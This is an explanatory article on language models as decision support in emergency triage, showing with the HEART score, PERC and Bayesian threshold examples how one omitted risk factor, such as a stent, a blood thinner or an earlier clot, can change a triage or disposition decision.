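# Language models as decision support in emergency triage, and the risk of one omitted risk factor

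## How emergency triage works and where language models enter

Triage means sorting patients who arrive at an emergency department by how urgently they need care. A nurse usually does this in a few minutes, before a doctor has seen the patient, and the result determines who waits. A physician later decides the patient's disposition, which is whether the patient goes home, stays for observation, or moves to a ward or to intensive care. Researchers are now testing large language models (LLMs) as an aid to both decisions. An LLM is trained on text and produces its answer word by word from the text it receives. Used this way, it is a form of clinical decision support, which is software that gives a clinician information or a recommendation about a particular patient while the clinician decides. Either decision can depend on one fact in the patient's history, and an answer that omits that fact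 may read just as well as one that uses it.

### One patient, from the door to disposition

The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) includes the case of a 72-year-old woman whose chief complaint, the reason she gives for coming, is an infected cat bite on her left hand. The nurse records a temperature of 37.5°C, a heart rate of 105, a respiratory rate of 24 breaths a minute, and an oxygen saturation of 91% on the oxygen the patient normally uses. The nurse then takes a brief history and learns that the patient has advanced chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, inhales a steroid for it every day, and does not feel short of breath.

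Her breathing rate and oxygen level are abnormal, but her lung condition could explain both, and she reports similar oxygen readings at home. On that basis, she belongs at level 3 of the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a scale that runs from 1, the most urgent, to 5. But she also takes a steroid, which can blunt the immune response, so she could have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, without looking very ill. The association therefore assigns her to level 2. A nurse who hears about her lungs but not the steroid will probably leave her at level 3.

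In the medical assessment that follows triage, a physician takes a fuller history, examines the patient, orders tests, starts treatment and then decides the disposition. The triage level does not determine that decision. A patient with dangerously low blood sugar is level 1 but may still go home once the sugar is back up. The Emergency Nurses Association says staff should not revise the level after a physician has seen the patient, because the scale describes the patient only at arrival.

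Triage leaves little time to take a patient's history. In *The Diagnostic Evaluation of the SINEH Cardiopulmonary Triage Scale*, a study of 145 patients with chest pain or breathlessness, triage took 2.4 minutes on average and never more than five.

### The four decision points

About 94% of US emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), according to the Emergency Nurses Association. The triage nurse works through four questions in a fixed order and stops early for the sickest patients.

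| Point | Question | What the answer rests on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Does the patient need a lifesaving intervention now? | Appearance, breathing, pulse, responsiveness | Yes: level 1 |
| B | Is this a high-risk situation, new confusion, or severe pain or distress? | Complaint, history and risk factors, supported by vital signs | Yes: level 2 |
| C | How many kinds of resource will the patient need? | The nurse's experience of similar patients | None: level 5; one: level 4; two or more: level 3 |
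| D | Are the vital signs in the danger zone? | Heart rate, breathing rate and oxygen, read against history and medicines | Yes: reassess, often to level 2 |

Point A needs almost no history because an unresponsive patient or a blocked airway is obvious. The nurse should not delay care to complete a set of vital signs.

Nurses use most of the patient's history at point B. Fever alone may mean very little, but it means level 2 in a patient who is on chemotherapy or has a transplanted organ. A nosebleed in someone who takes warfarin or another blood thinner is also level 2, as is headache, chest pain or abdominal pain in a pregnant patient. The handbook adds that patients may not disclose a pregnancy. Nurses do badly at point B, with an accuracy of about 43% in research the association cites.

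At point C, the nurse predicts how many kinds of resource the patient will need. A blood count and an electrolyte panel count as one kind because both are laboratory tests, while a blood count and a chest X-ray count as two.

Point D calls for judgement even though it uses numerical limits, which for adults are 100 heartbeats and 20 breaths a minute and an oxygen saturation of 92%. In one of the handbook's examples, a 34-year-old with abdominal pain and a heart rate of 102 stays at level 3 because everything else is normal. It is more dangerous to make the opposite mistake and overlook a serious illness because the pulse looks normal. Beta blockers slow the heart and can keep the pulse looking normal while blood pressure falls, so vital signs are hard to interpret without the medication list.

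Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, describe the algorithm differently. They treat points A and B as questions that the chief complaint and first vital signs resolve, before the interview brings out any history. This is true of many patients but not of the nosebleed, where nothing in the complaint or the pulse points to warfarin. A tool designer who accepts their description has little reason to collect history before asking for a triage level.

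### Undertriage, overtriage and the human baseline

Undertriage means rating a patient as less urgent than the reference judgement, and overtriage means rating the patient as more urgent. The reference may be an expert's opinion or a record of what the patient turned out to need.

The two errors are not equally harmful. An undertriaged patient waits while an untreated illness gets worse, and the harm may be permanent. Overtriage takes a bed and staff time away from other patients, and the harm to each of them is usually small, though in a crowded department some of them are seriously ill too. *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care* reports that the American College of Surgeons has suggested accepting 5% undertriage and 25–35% overtriage for injured patients. Those figures give a rough idea of how much overtriage is acceptable to limit undertriage. The same weighing of harms is used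 to set a decision threshold, which is the probability of disease above which testing, treating or admitting does more good than harm.

Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023) made the largest measurement of how often people triage patients incorrectly. In *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, they analysed 5,315,176 adult visits to 21 emergency departments of Kaiser Permanente Northern California between 2016 and 2020. They used health records to identify errors from the care each patient went on to receive. A level 3 patient counted as undertriaged if a critical intervention followed, such as ventilation or certain emergency drugs. A patient at level 2 or 3 counted as overtriaged if they used fewer than two kinds of resource. Clinicians who checked these rules against 200 charts agreed with the result in 96% of them.

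By this measure nurses mistriaged 32.2% of visits, undertriaging 3.3% and overtriaging 28.9%. The 3.3% is a share of all visits, and most people who come to an emergency department are not critically ill, so it understates how often nurses undertriage those who are. Among patients who needed a critical intervention, nurses had assigned only 65.9% to level 1 or 2. The rest included stroke patients at level 4 who needed clot-dissolving drugs, and patients in septic shock at level 3. A tool that is claimed to match human triage should be compared with nurses on critically ill patients as well as on all visits.

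Some of this error is due to hindsight, because the method assumes the nurse could have known at the door what the patient would later need. The definition of overtriage also wrongly includes patients whom the nurse correctly rated level 2 for severe pain but who then used fewer than two kinds of resource. The departments used version 4 of the scale. Version 5, released in 2023, removed two questions at point B but left the algorithm otherwise "fundamentally unchanged", according to the association, so the older figures are probably a fair guide to current practice, though they do not measure it.

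After adjusting for other differences, the study found that patients taking insulin or a sulfonylurea (tablets that lower blood sugar) had a 30% higher risk of undertriage, and patients with a recent stay in intensive care had a 37% higher risk. Concentrated glucose, the treatment for severely low blood sugar, was the most common drug of its class given to undertriaged level 3 patients, and more than half of those who received it were on insulin or a sulfonylurea. Sax and colleagues suggest that flagging such medicines in the record could help. Patients on chemotherapy had a 14% lower risk, perhaps because nurses are more alert to the danger in their case, though the study did not test the reason.

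*Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2025), a newer study by the same group, examined how undertriage affects care. It followed 5,929 patients from the same departments who had one of three diagnoses: subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain), aortic dissection (a tear in the wall of the body's main artery) or a major type of heart attack known as STEMI. All three are must-not-miss diagnoses, which may be unlikely in a given patient but cause grave harm if treated late. Nurses undertriaged 36.7% of these patients. Fewer than half of the patients with a dissection came in complaining of chest pain, and fewer than half of those with a haemorrhage came in complaining of headache.

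For undertriaged patients with a dissection, physicians ordered the chest scan after 46.1 minutes instead of 37.2, and the drug that eases strain on the artery after 48.3 minutes instead of 30.7. For those with a haemorrhage, they ordered the scan only 2.4 minutes later, which may not matter clinically, but ordered blood pressure medicine 33.3 minutes later. For heart attacks, the differences were under a minute. Every department in the study had a protocol for triage nurses to quickly obtain a heart tracing when they suspected a heart attack, which appears to have protected patients whose triage level was wrong. The study did not measure deaths or disability, so the harm from these delays is inferred from other research.

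Other estimates vary widely. The review *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care* cites one set of studies with accuracy around 60% and about 23% undertriage, a Korean study with 14.7% total error, and a Brazilian one with 17%. Much of this variation may come from the choice of reference standard, which is a reason to distrust comparisons between a model's error rate and a nurse's unless both were measured against the same standard.

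### What a language model does with a triage note

Someone has to describe the patient in text before a language model can answer. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (Zhang, 2026), a single-author preprint, includes a template for this. The template produces a remark on the patient's circumstances, such as insurance or means of arrival, followed by one long sentence giving the patient's gender, race, age, chief complaint, vital signs and pain score. It has no slot for earlier diagnoses or medicines, so it would describe the woman with the cat bite as a 72-year-old with an infected hand and some abnormal readings, without mentioning her steroid.

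The model splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses patterns learned in training to calculate how probable each possible next token is. It adds one token to the text and repeats the calculation. Srirag and colleagues put the ESI rules in the prompt, followed by the patient's record or a conversation with the nurse, and required the reply to be the word "Triage" and a digit from 1 to 5. In their basic set-up, they took the most probable token each time, so the triage level is the digit to which the model gives the highest probability. The prompt contains the four decision points, but the calculation need not follow them in order. Some models first write out some reasoning, which becomes part of the text used to calculate the answer.

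In Zhang's format, the model gave a score and then a short justification. Because gpt-4o-mini, the model in that study, wrote the score first, the justification cannot have led to it. The justification may be sensible, but it doesn't show how the model arrived at the score.

Earlier triage models used structured fields (numbers and codes in fixed columns) to estimate the probability of a defined outcome, such as admission or death. Sax and colleagues note that several of these models identified high-risk patients with higher sensitivity than the ESI. Such a model can use only facts that its designers made a column for, so it cannot account for blood thinners if no column records them. But if a column exists and is empty, software can detect and mark the missing value, as Sax and colleagues did in their 2023 analysis.

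An LLM reads free text instead of fixed columns, so it can use a remark like "on a thinner since the clot in her leg" even if no designer foresaw it. This is much of the appeal of LLMs in triage. The drawback is that free text has no empty field to show that a fact is missing. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, a Greek study of 39,375 emergency cases, Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the patient's age and symptoms, plus vital signs and level of consciousness if the triage doctors had recorded them. If they had not, the case description was shorter but the task stayed the same. Free text can also make the output invalid. The researchers had to discard between 2.1% and 9.6% of each model's answers, some because they named clinics that do not exist, an error that a model with a fixed list of outputs cannot make.

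### Three uses and two kinds of error

A model that advises the triage nurse uses the patient's complaint, the vital signs and whatever the nurse has learned in a two-minute interview. It outputs an urgency level while the nurse is still with the patient and can ask another question.

Advice to the physician on disposition comes later, when blood results, a heart tracing and a proper examination may be available. The stakes also differ, because a wrong discharge ends observation. Nedos and colleagues asked the models for triage and disposition answers together, using only the triage text. The models had to give an ESI level, one of fifteen destinations in the hospital, and a 1 or 0 for admission. Their agreement with the physicians on admission was moderate at best, but this is weak evidence of how they would do with a complete work-up.

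The third use is advice to a patient at home who wants to know whether to come in. Usually nobody has measured anything, and the patient decides what to mention. No clinician reads the answer before the patient acts on it, so strictly speaking this is not clinical decision support.

In all these settings, it helps to distinguish risk factors from red flags. A red flag is a symptom or sign that points to a dangerous condition, such as a headache that peaks within seconds, which suggests bleeding around the brain. Patients tend to mention it when they describe their complaint, because it is what frightened them. A risk factor is a fact about the patient that raises the probability of a dangerous condition, such as an earlier blood clot, an organ transplant or a daily blood thinner. The patient may have lived with it for years and see no connection with today's problem, so somebody has to ask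 about it or find it in the record.

Errors also divide into two kinds. An error of commission is a wrong or harmful statement or recommendation, such as writing that the man with the nosebleed takes no blood thinners when his record lists warfarin. An error of omission is a failure to ask, mention or recommend something that was needed. For the same man, the model might explain how to pinch the nose and lean forward, assign level 4, and never bring up blood thinners. Either error can lead to undertriage. A nurse who checks the answer against the chart can find the first error but may miss the second, because every sentence in that answer may be true.

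## Why one missing risk factor can reverse a decision

Leaving warfarin out of the nosebleed case changes what the nurse should do, while leaving out an old knee operation would not. Whether an omission changes the decision depends on how close the patient is to the point where a clinician would act differently, and how far the omitted fact moves the patient towards that point. Two short formulas express this.

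### The threshold and the odds

Pauker and Kassirer worked out where the point lies in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). Suppose a clinician has to decide on a treatment without knowing whether the patient has the disease. Let B be the net benefit of treating someone who has it, and H the net harm of treating someone who does not. If the probability of disease is p, treating everyone like this patient gains p × B on average and costs (1 − p) × H. The gain and the cost are equal at the decision threshold:

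threshold = H / (H + B)

*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the treatment threshold as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the harm of treating a healthy one. The threshold therefore depends only on the ratio of B to H. If B is 49 times H, the threshold is 1/50, or 2%.

Pauker and Kassirer also allowed for tests, which gives two thresholds. The clinician should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, and should treat without testing above the upper one. A test is worth doing only between the two, where its result can change the treatment.

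The second formula is Bayes' rule, which shows how a new fact changes the probability of disease. It is simplest in odds, meaning the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease:

odds after the fact = odds before the fact × likelihood ratio

A risk factor's likelihood ratio is its frequency among people with the disease divided by its frequency among people without it. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds of disease unchanged. According to the review *Does This Patient With Chest Pain Have Acute Coronary Syndrome?* (2015), about 10% of patients with acute chest pain have acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart muscle that includes heart attacks. That is odds of 1 to 9, or 0.11. The review gives a likelihood ratio of 2.7 for peripheral arterial disease, a narrowing of arteries outside the heart. If a patient with chest pain also has this condition,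 the odds rise to 0.11 × 2.7 = 0.30, and the probability rises to 23%.

Clinicians seldom use the threshold formula explicitly. Djulbegovic and colleagues say its results often look implausible compared with what doctors do, and they suggest two reasons. The first is that people value harms and benefits differently. The threshold doubles for a patient who minds the harm of treatment twice as much as the harm of the disease. The second is that the formula can count the same thing twice when the disease is the event that treatment is meant to prevent, as with a heart attack. In that case the correct threshold is the same or lower. A figure such as 2% is therefore a judgement, and another clinician could reasonably choose a different one.

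### The chest pain patient with the forgotten stent

Emergency physicians often use the HEART score to decide whether someone with chest pain can go home. It gives 0, 1 or 2 points for each of five items: history, electrocardiogram (ECG, a heart tracing), age, risk factors, and troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. *HEART Score Agreement Between Attending and Resident Emergency Medicine Physicians* describes a total of 3 or less as low risk and safe for discharge without a later stress test.

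The patient below is invented. The points follow the scoring table in Backus, Six and colleagues (2013), *A prospective validation of the HEART score for chest pain patients*.

| Item | Finding | Stent forgotten | Stent known |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | Moderately suspicious | 1 | 1 |
| ECG | Normal | 0 | 0 |
| Age | 52 | 1 | 1 |
| Risk factors | Smoker, with or without the earlier stent | 1 | 2 |
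| Troponin | Normal | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 3 | 4 |

One or two risk factors score 1 point, so smoking alone scores 1. Three or more score 2, and so does any history of atherosclerotic disease, the build-up of fatty deposits that narrows arteries. A coronary stent is a small tube that holds such an artery open, so the stent alone scores 2 points. Including it raises the patient's risk-factor score from 1 to 2 and the total from 3 to 4, so the patient is no longer in the group that doctors can send home.

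Many patients with chest pain already have a stent. Of the 2,388 patients Backus and colleagues followed at ten Dutch hospitals, 21.4% had previously had a percutaneous coronary intervention, the catheter procedure in which doctors usually place a stent.

A similar omission seems to have happened with a real patient. *Prehospital use of a modified HEART Pathway and point-of-care troponin* lists seven people whom ambulance crews scored as low risk and who had a cardiac event within 30 days. One was a 54-year-old man with known coronary artery disease and a score of 3. His history accounted for 2 points and his age should account for the third, so the crew apparently gave him no points for the disease. Counting it would have raised his score to 5. However, his heart attack was the type caused by a mismatch between the heart's oxygen supply and demand, and the notes record cocaine use, so the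 missing points may not have been the most important factor.

Another man on the list, aged 53, also had known coronary disease and a score of 3, but he had no points for his history. His age and his disease add up to 3, so the crew probably counted correctly and he still came out as low risk. A later version of the score, the HEART Pathway, prevents this. *Scoring systems for the triage and assessment of short-term cardiovascular risk* explains that it keeps anyone with known coronary disease out of the low-risk group, whatever their total. Under that version, the stent alone would rule out a low-risk result, even for a patient with no other points.

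### Why a group's event rate is not the patient's own risk

Backus and colleagues counted how many patients had a major cardiac event within six weeks. These events included heart attacks, deaths from any cause, procedures to reopen or bypass a coronary artery, and coronary narrowings that doctors could have treated with such a procedure but chose to manage without one. The rate was 1.7% among patients who scored 0 to 3, 16.6% for scores of 4 to 6, and 50.1% for scores of 7 to 10.

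The 16.6% rate is an average over everyone in the middle group, including people with scores of 5 and 6 and people with abnormal ECGs or raised troponin. This man has none of these, so it doesn't follow that the stent raises his risk from 1.7% to 16.6%.

The Dutch counts give a rough estimate of how much his extra point raises his risk. Of the patients who had an event, 66.6% had 2 points for risk factors and 28.5% had 1 point. Of those without an event, 52.0% had 2 points and 36.8% had 1. Dividing each percentage for patients with an event by the matching percentage for those without gives likelihood ratios of about 1.28 for 2 points and 0.77 for 1 point, so moving from 1 point to 2 multiplies the odds by about 1.65. If his risk without the stent was 1.7%, it becomes about 2.8%, which is still much closer to 1.7% than to 16.6%. This estimate assumes that the item works independently of the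 others, and it groups people with stents with people who simply had three risk factors, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

The smaller change can still matter. *Elevated Major Adverse Cardiac Event (MACE) Risk With a HEART Score* (Janese, Byun-Andersen and colleagues, 2025) cites 2% as the generally accepted limit for sending a patient home, and 2.8% is above it.

*60-day major adverse cardiac events in emergency department patients* (2020), a large American study, covers patients more like him. It includes 13,521 visits by people who scored 4 or more but had normal repeated troponin tests and no sign on the ECG that the heart lacked blood. Within 60 days, 2.0% had a heart attack, cardiac arrest or cardiogenic shock (failure of the heart to pump enough blood), or died. Including procedures to restore blood flow, the figure was 4.4%. The man in the example has had only one troponin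 test, so even this group is not a perfect match.

Janese and colleagues found the same rate, 4.4%, below the cut-off. At a hospital in Shreveport, Louisiana, 21 of 478 patients with scores of 3 or less had an event within 90 days. All 21 had scored 3, so the rate at that score must have been higher. They counted strokes and hospital stays for heart failure as events, which Backus and colleagues did not. Davis (2019), in *A HEART Score of Five Is Low Risk?*, summarises a study of 29,196 Californian patients in which only 1.1% of those with a score of 5 died or had a heart attack within 30 days. That study excluded everyone whom doctors diagnosed with a heart attack during the visit, and Davis advises caution about it.

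The probability that remains after a low score also depends on how common acute coronary syndrome is among the hospital's chest pain patients. The 2015 review reports a likelihood ratio of 0.20 for a score of 0 to 3. A score in that range lowers the probability to 2.2% at a hospital where 10% of these patients have the syndrome, and to 4.8% where 20% do.

Doctors also notice things that the score leaves out. In *Comparison of usual care and the HEART score*, 524 patients had a low score. Doctors sent 401 of them home and kept 123 in hospital. Within 30 days, 1.5% of those sent home had an event, compared with 17.1% of those kept. Some of the gap may come from procedures that only the patients in hospital received, but the doctors had also picked out sicker patients. Of those they kept, 4.9% were already having a heart attack, compared with 0.2% of those they sent home.

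HEART's points are approximate. According to *Risk Scores for Patients with Chest Pain*, the designers of HEART chose its items by expert opinion, without fitting them to data. *Prognostic Factors in Chest Pain Patients* (2016) later checked the weights by regression on the Dutch patients and broadly supported them. An adjusted version was only slightly better than the original at separating patients with and without events. HEART is a reasonable way to sort patients into groups, but one point does not represent a fixed amount of risk.

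### A lung clot, and a rule that one answer ends

A pulmonary embolism is a blood clot lodged in the arteries of the lung. The pulmonary embolism rule-out criteria, or PERC, help doctors decide when even a blood test for it is unnecessary. Jeffrey Kline and his colleagues derived the rule in *Clinical criteria to prevent unnecessary diagnostic testing in emergency department patients* (2004) from 21 variables recorded for 3,148 patients at ten US hospitals. The rule uses eight of those variables.

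The doctor must first judge a clot unlikely, with a probability under 15%. The doctor then has to answer "no" to all eight of these questions:

- Is the patient 50 or older?
- Is the pulse 100 or more?
- Is the oxygen saturation below 95% on room air?
- Is the patient coughing up blood?
- Is the patient taking oestrogen?
- Has the patient had a clot in a vein or in the lung before?
- Has the patient had surgery or an injury in the past four weeks that required a breathing tube or a hospital stay?
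- Is one leg swollen?

PERC doesn't add the answers into a score, so a single "yes" means it can't rule out pulmonary embolism, even if the other seven answers are reassuring. The nurse can check the pulse, oxygen saturation and legs, and a patient who coughs up blood will probably mention it. Oestrogen use, earlier clots and recent operations are easier to miss.

The 2004 paper used Pauker and Kassirer's method to set the threshold for testing at a 1.8% chance of a clot. Under that method, a 1.8% threshold means that testing a patient who has a clot does about 55 times as much good as testing a patient without one does harm. Most of the harm comes from the CT scan of the lung arteries that a positive blood test requires. *PERC rule to exclude the diagnosis of pulmonary embolism* explains that below 1.8% the scan's risks outweigh its benefits. Among the low-risk patients who met the criteria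 in 2004, 1.4% had a clot, just under the threshold.

Suppose a 38-year-old woman has a sharp pain when she breathes in. Her doctor thinks a clot is unlikely, her readings are normal, and her notes do not mention an earlier clot. For illustration, assume that her starting risk is 1.5% and that an earlier clot has a likelihood ratio of 3.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Starting odds | 0.015 / 0.985 | 0.0152 |
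| Odds with an earlier clot | 0.0152 × 3 | 0.0457 |
| Back to a probability | 0.0457 / 1.0457 | about 4.4% |

With a 1.5% risk of a clot, she is below the threshold and should go without the test, but with a 4.4% risk she is well above it and should have one. Most patients with a 4.4% risk have no clot, so skipping the test usually causes no harm, which makes the error hard for doctors to learn from.

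The invented figures give a plausible result. *Prospective multicenter evaluation of the pulmonary embolism rule-out criteria* (Kline, Courtney and colleagues, 2008) covers 8,138 patients at 13 emergency departments, followed for 45 days. Doctors had a low suspicion of a clot in 5,425 of them. Of these, 1,666 also had eight "no" answers, and 1.0% of that group had a clot or died. From the paper's counts, about 4% of the other low-suspicion patients, who had at least one "yes", had a clot. This figure is also an average over a mixed group, since one "yes" may be an age of 51 and another a swollen leg.

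Every patient in the 2008 study had a test for a clot anyway, so the study does not measure what happens when doctors rely on PERC to skip the test. Kline and colleagues also warn that the rule may be unsafe in places where clots are more common.

### Denied, not mentioned and not asked

The woman's notes do not mention earlier clots, and a reader who has only the notes cannot tell why. It may be that nobody asked her, in which case the answer is unknown. She may have denied having any, and the nurse did not write that down. Or she may have said yes, and the nurse left it out.

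A patient's denial of a risk factor is fairly good evidence that it is absent, though patients do forget things or misunderstand the question. No mention of the risk factor is weaker evidence, but it is easy to mistake for a denial. The lowest grade for risk factors in the HEART table, "No risk factors known", applies equally well to a patient who has denied every risk factor on the list and to one whom nobody has asked.

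In Kline and colleagues' study of PERC, doctors filled in an electronic form that defined every field and did not accept missing entries. A doctor therefore had to enter each of the eight "no" answers, although the form could not prove that the doctor had asked the patient. The 1.0% rate applies to patients assessed in this way, so it cannot be used to estimate the risk of a patient whose notes mention none of the eight items.

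The more reliably notes record a risk factor, the more its absence from them lowers the probability that the patient has it. Suppose that 10% of patients have had an earlier clot and that the notes record it for 70% of them. Out of 1,000 patients, 100 have had a clot, and the notes mention it for 70 and omit it for 30. The other 900 have not had one, and their notes don't mention one. Of the 930 patients whose notes don't mention a clot, 30 have had one, or about 3.2%.

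The 10% is realistic, since 11% of the patients in the 2008 study had had a clot before. The 70% is illustrative. With the Dutch figure of 21.4% for the stent and the same 70%, about 7.5% of patients whose notes don't mention the procedure would have had it.

Recording denials changes the result. If the nurse writes "no earlier clots" for half of the 900 patients who have had none, only 480 sets of notes don't mention earlier clots, and the same 30 patients make up 6.3% of them. A missing entry is therefore more worrying in a department that keeps better notes, because it more often means that nobody asked. Software can make this adjustment only if it can tell the three situations apart.

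### What one question is worth

In decision analysis, the value of information is how much a piece of information improves decisions, before subtracting the time, money or other burden of getting it. A question has no value if every possible answer leads to the same action.

Among 1,000 patients like the woman with chest pain, all with notes that don't record whether they have had a clot before, the average risk is 1.5%. That is below the threshold for testing, so if the doctor asks nothing more, the best policy is to test none of them. If the doctor asks each of them about earlier clots, about 32 say yes. Their risk is 4.4%, so they should have the test, and one or two of them will have a clot. The risk for the other 968 falls slightly, to 1.4%, so the best policy is still not to test them.

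The formula can also be used to weigh the benefits of testing against its harms. If the harm of testing one person without a clot counts as one unit, the benefit of testing one person with a clot is about 55 units. Asking the question and testing the 32 patients who say yes produces a net gain of about 46 units. Testing all 1,000 without asking produces a net loss of about 167 units, because so many healthy people have needless tests and scans. A triage tool that recommends testing everyone to be safe therefore does worse than asking a single question, and worse than testing nobody.

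This assumes that patients answer correctly and that asking the question takes almost no time. One question about clots takes a few seconds, but a nurse with two minutes for an interview cannot ask about everything. A question is worth asking if one of its possible answers would change the plan and enough patients would give that answer.

Average accuracy barely reflects the harm of not asking about a risk factor. Suppose a model assumes that patients have never had a clot if their notes don't mention one, and makes no other errors. In the earlier group of 1,000 patients, 100 have had a clot, and the notes for 30 of them don't mention it. The model can be wrong for at most these 30, so its overall accuracy is at least 97%, but its accuracy among the 100 patients with a previous clot may be as low as 70%. An evaluation that counts only missed clots is even less sensitive, because at a risk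 of 4.4%, only one or two of the 30 would be expected to have a current clot.

Sax and colleagues found a similar gap between nurses' undertriage rates for all visits and for critically ill patients. Average accuracy is still useful for comparing tools on ordinary cases. Testing whether a tool depends on a particular fact requires deleting that fact from a case and comparing the tool's answers with and without it.

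### Facts that change nothing and facts that decide

Most omissions are harmless. If a smoker with diabetes and high blood pressure also has a stent that is left out, the HEART score doesn't change, because the other three risk factors already give 2 points, the maximum for the risk-factor item. About 55% of the Dutch patients already had the maximum for this item. Adding the stent also doesn't change the risk group of a patient who scores 8 without it.

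PERC works the same way. A 60-year-old already fails the rule because of age, so an earlier clot does not change the result. The clot might still affect what the doctor does next, but not the decision to go on investigating. In the 2008 study, 76% of patients had at least one "yes", which is enough to fail the rule.

Some risk factors are also weaker evidence than people commonly assume. TheNNT's *Acute Coronary Syndrome*, a summary of the 2015 review, concludes that traditional risk factors such as diabetes and high blood pressure are not useful predictors of acute coronary syndrome in a patient with chest pain. They raise the chance of developing heart disease over many years, but they do little to show whether it is causing today's pain. The review found that an earlier abnormal stress test was stronger evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 3.1. Leaving mild high blood pressure out of a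 patient summary probably loses little, and listing every such fact would make the important ones harder to find.

Whether a fact changes the decision to test depends on the patient's current risk as well as on the fact. The fact moves a patient over the testing threshold only if its likelihood ratio is larger than the threshold odds divided by the patient's current odds. With a threshold of 1.8%, a patient at 1.5% needs a ratio of only about 1.2, so even weak evidence is enough, while a patient at 0.3% needs a ratio of about 6. A patient at 5% is already over the threshold, so a fact that raises the risk further does not change the decision.

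The omitted fact must also add information that the rest of the notes don't contain. If the notes already mention coronary artery disease, the stent is partly the same information, and multiplying both likelihood ratios would count the overlap twice. The stent adds the most information when it is the only evidence of the disease in the notes, but in that case nothing else would alert a reader that it had been left out.

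A fact can reverse a decision by changing the harm or benefit of acting, even if the probability of disease stays the same. The CT scan for a lung clot uses a dye that can damage the kidneys. If poor kidney function doubles the harm of testing and the benefit stays the same, the threshold rises from 1.8% to about 3.5%, and a patient with a 3% risk should no longer have the test. Warfarin lowers the threshold for seeing the man with the nosebleed early, because it makes the bleeding less likely to stop by itself, so seeing him early does more good.

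## Where language models are used in emergency care

Some emergency departments use LLMs with live patients, but mainly to write notes. There is no confirmed public example of a department where nurses routinely use an LLM to set triage levels, though one could exist unreported because hospitals don't have to announce the software they use. The closest documented case is a Hong Kong pilot in which an LLM only translated Chinese into English and a fixed set of rules determined the triage level.

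The table lists the main uses, starting with the best documented.

| Use | Who uses it | What goes in | What comes out | Who can override it | Outcome data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing notes in emergency departments | Physicians and other clinicians | The conversation with the patient | A draft note | The clinician who signs the note | Charges and waiting times, from a vendor |
| Hong Kong triage pilot | Triage nurses | Speech at the triage desk | Follow-up questions and sometimes a triage level | The nurse | Accuracy and speed in 100 patients |
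| Boston urgent-care pilot | Patients with a booked visit | Typed answers | Possible diagnoses and a summary for the clinician | A supervising physician, then the treating clinician | Safety stops and final diagnoses, with no comparison group |
| Chatbots and medical search tools | Individual physicians | Whatever the physician types | A written answer | The physician | Surveys of use |
| Consumer chatbots | Patients | Whatever the patient types or uploads | Written advice | Only the patient, until a clinician is involved | Personal accounts and tests on written cases |

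### Triage products that are not LLMs

Press reports often call any triage software "AI", which makes LLMs look more established in triage than they are. Reporters tend to confuse two commercial products, TriageGO and KATE, with LLMs, but both began as older kinds of machine learning. TriageGO estimates the probability of outcomes such as admission or intensive care. KATE compares the nurse's ESI level with patterns in past records and alerts the nurse if the level looks wrong. It uses the words in the triage note to classify the patient and does not compose an answer.

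*Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study in which nurses using an AI triage tool were better at identifying patients who needed critical care. The tool was probably TriageGO, though readers could easily assume from the headline that it was a chatbot.

A system at Mount Sinai in New York is only partly a language model. Epocrates' *AI triage tool lightens clinical load with early admission predictions* (2025) describes how it combines XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, with Bio-Clinical BERT, a language model that turns clinical text into numbers. The system predicts only whether a patient will be admitted. Researchers compared it with triage nurses on 46,912 visits to six emergency departments in September and October 2024. The system was right in 85.4% of visits and the nurses in 81.6%. It identified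 70.8% of the patients who were admitted, compared with 64.8% for the nurses. The study was observational and did not measure whether the predictions improved anyone's care.

Good results for products that output only a probability are weak evidence about LLMs. Both can be wrong, but an LLM can also give a fluent explanation that omits the patient's use of a blood thinner.

There is little evidence that AI triage in general benefits patients. Ashour and El-Banna (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, reviewed 27 studies published up to the end of 2025. In four of them, the models were good at ranking adults who became critically ill above those who did not. They conclude that this does not show that AI triage improves outcomes or is ready for routine use. They also estimate that AI triage could prevent 12 to 38 missed critical illnesses per 10,000 visits,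 but that figure comes from scenario modelling, and nobody has observed it in patients.

### Live use for notes and records

An ambient scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. University Hospital at Downstate in Brooklyn is piloting one with 50 physicians, some of them in the emergency department. PYMNTS's *Doctors Stop Typing as AI Takes Over the Chart* reports that the tool has drafted notes for more than 900 patient encounters since May, a figure from its vendor, Altera Digital Health.

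The largest figures also come from a vendor. Sayvant (2026) analysed more than 250,000 encounters in 50 emergency departments that use its scribe and compared them with past encounters. Physicians' charges per encounter rose by 2.5%, and patients waited 5.9% less time to see a physician. The announcement gives no results on missed diagnoses or on facts missing from the notes. Other changes in those departments since the earlier period may explain part of the shorter wait, although the company adjusted for several of them.

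A scribe doesn't recommend a triage level or a disposition, but the next clinician may rely on its note and so miss an earlier clot that the note leaves out. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) reports that GPT-4's summaries of 100 past visits to an emergency department in San Francisco omitted clinically relevant information in 47% of cases and included invented information in 42%. Most of the omissions concerned examination findings or the history of the complaint. The errors averaged 0.57 out of 7 for potential harm, and only three scored 4 or more, the level at which permanent harm is possible. GPT-4 is now an old model, and it worked from written records, so the 47% is not an estimate for current scribes.

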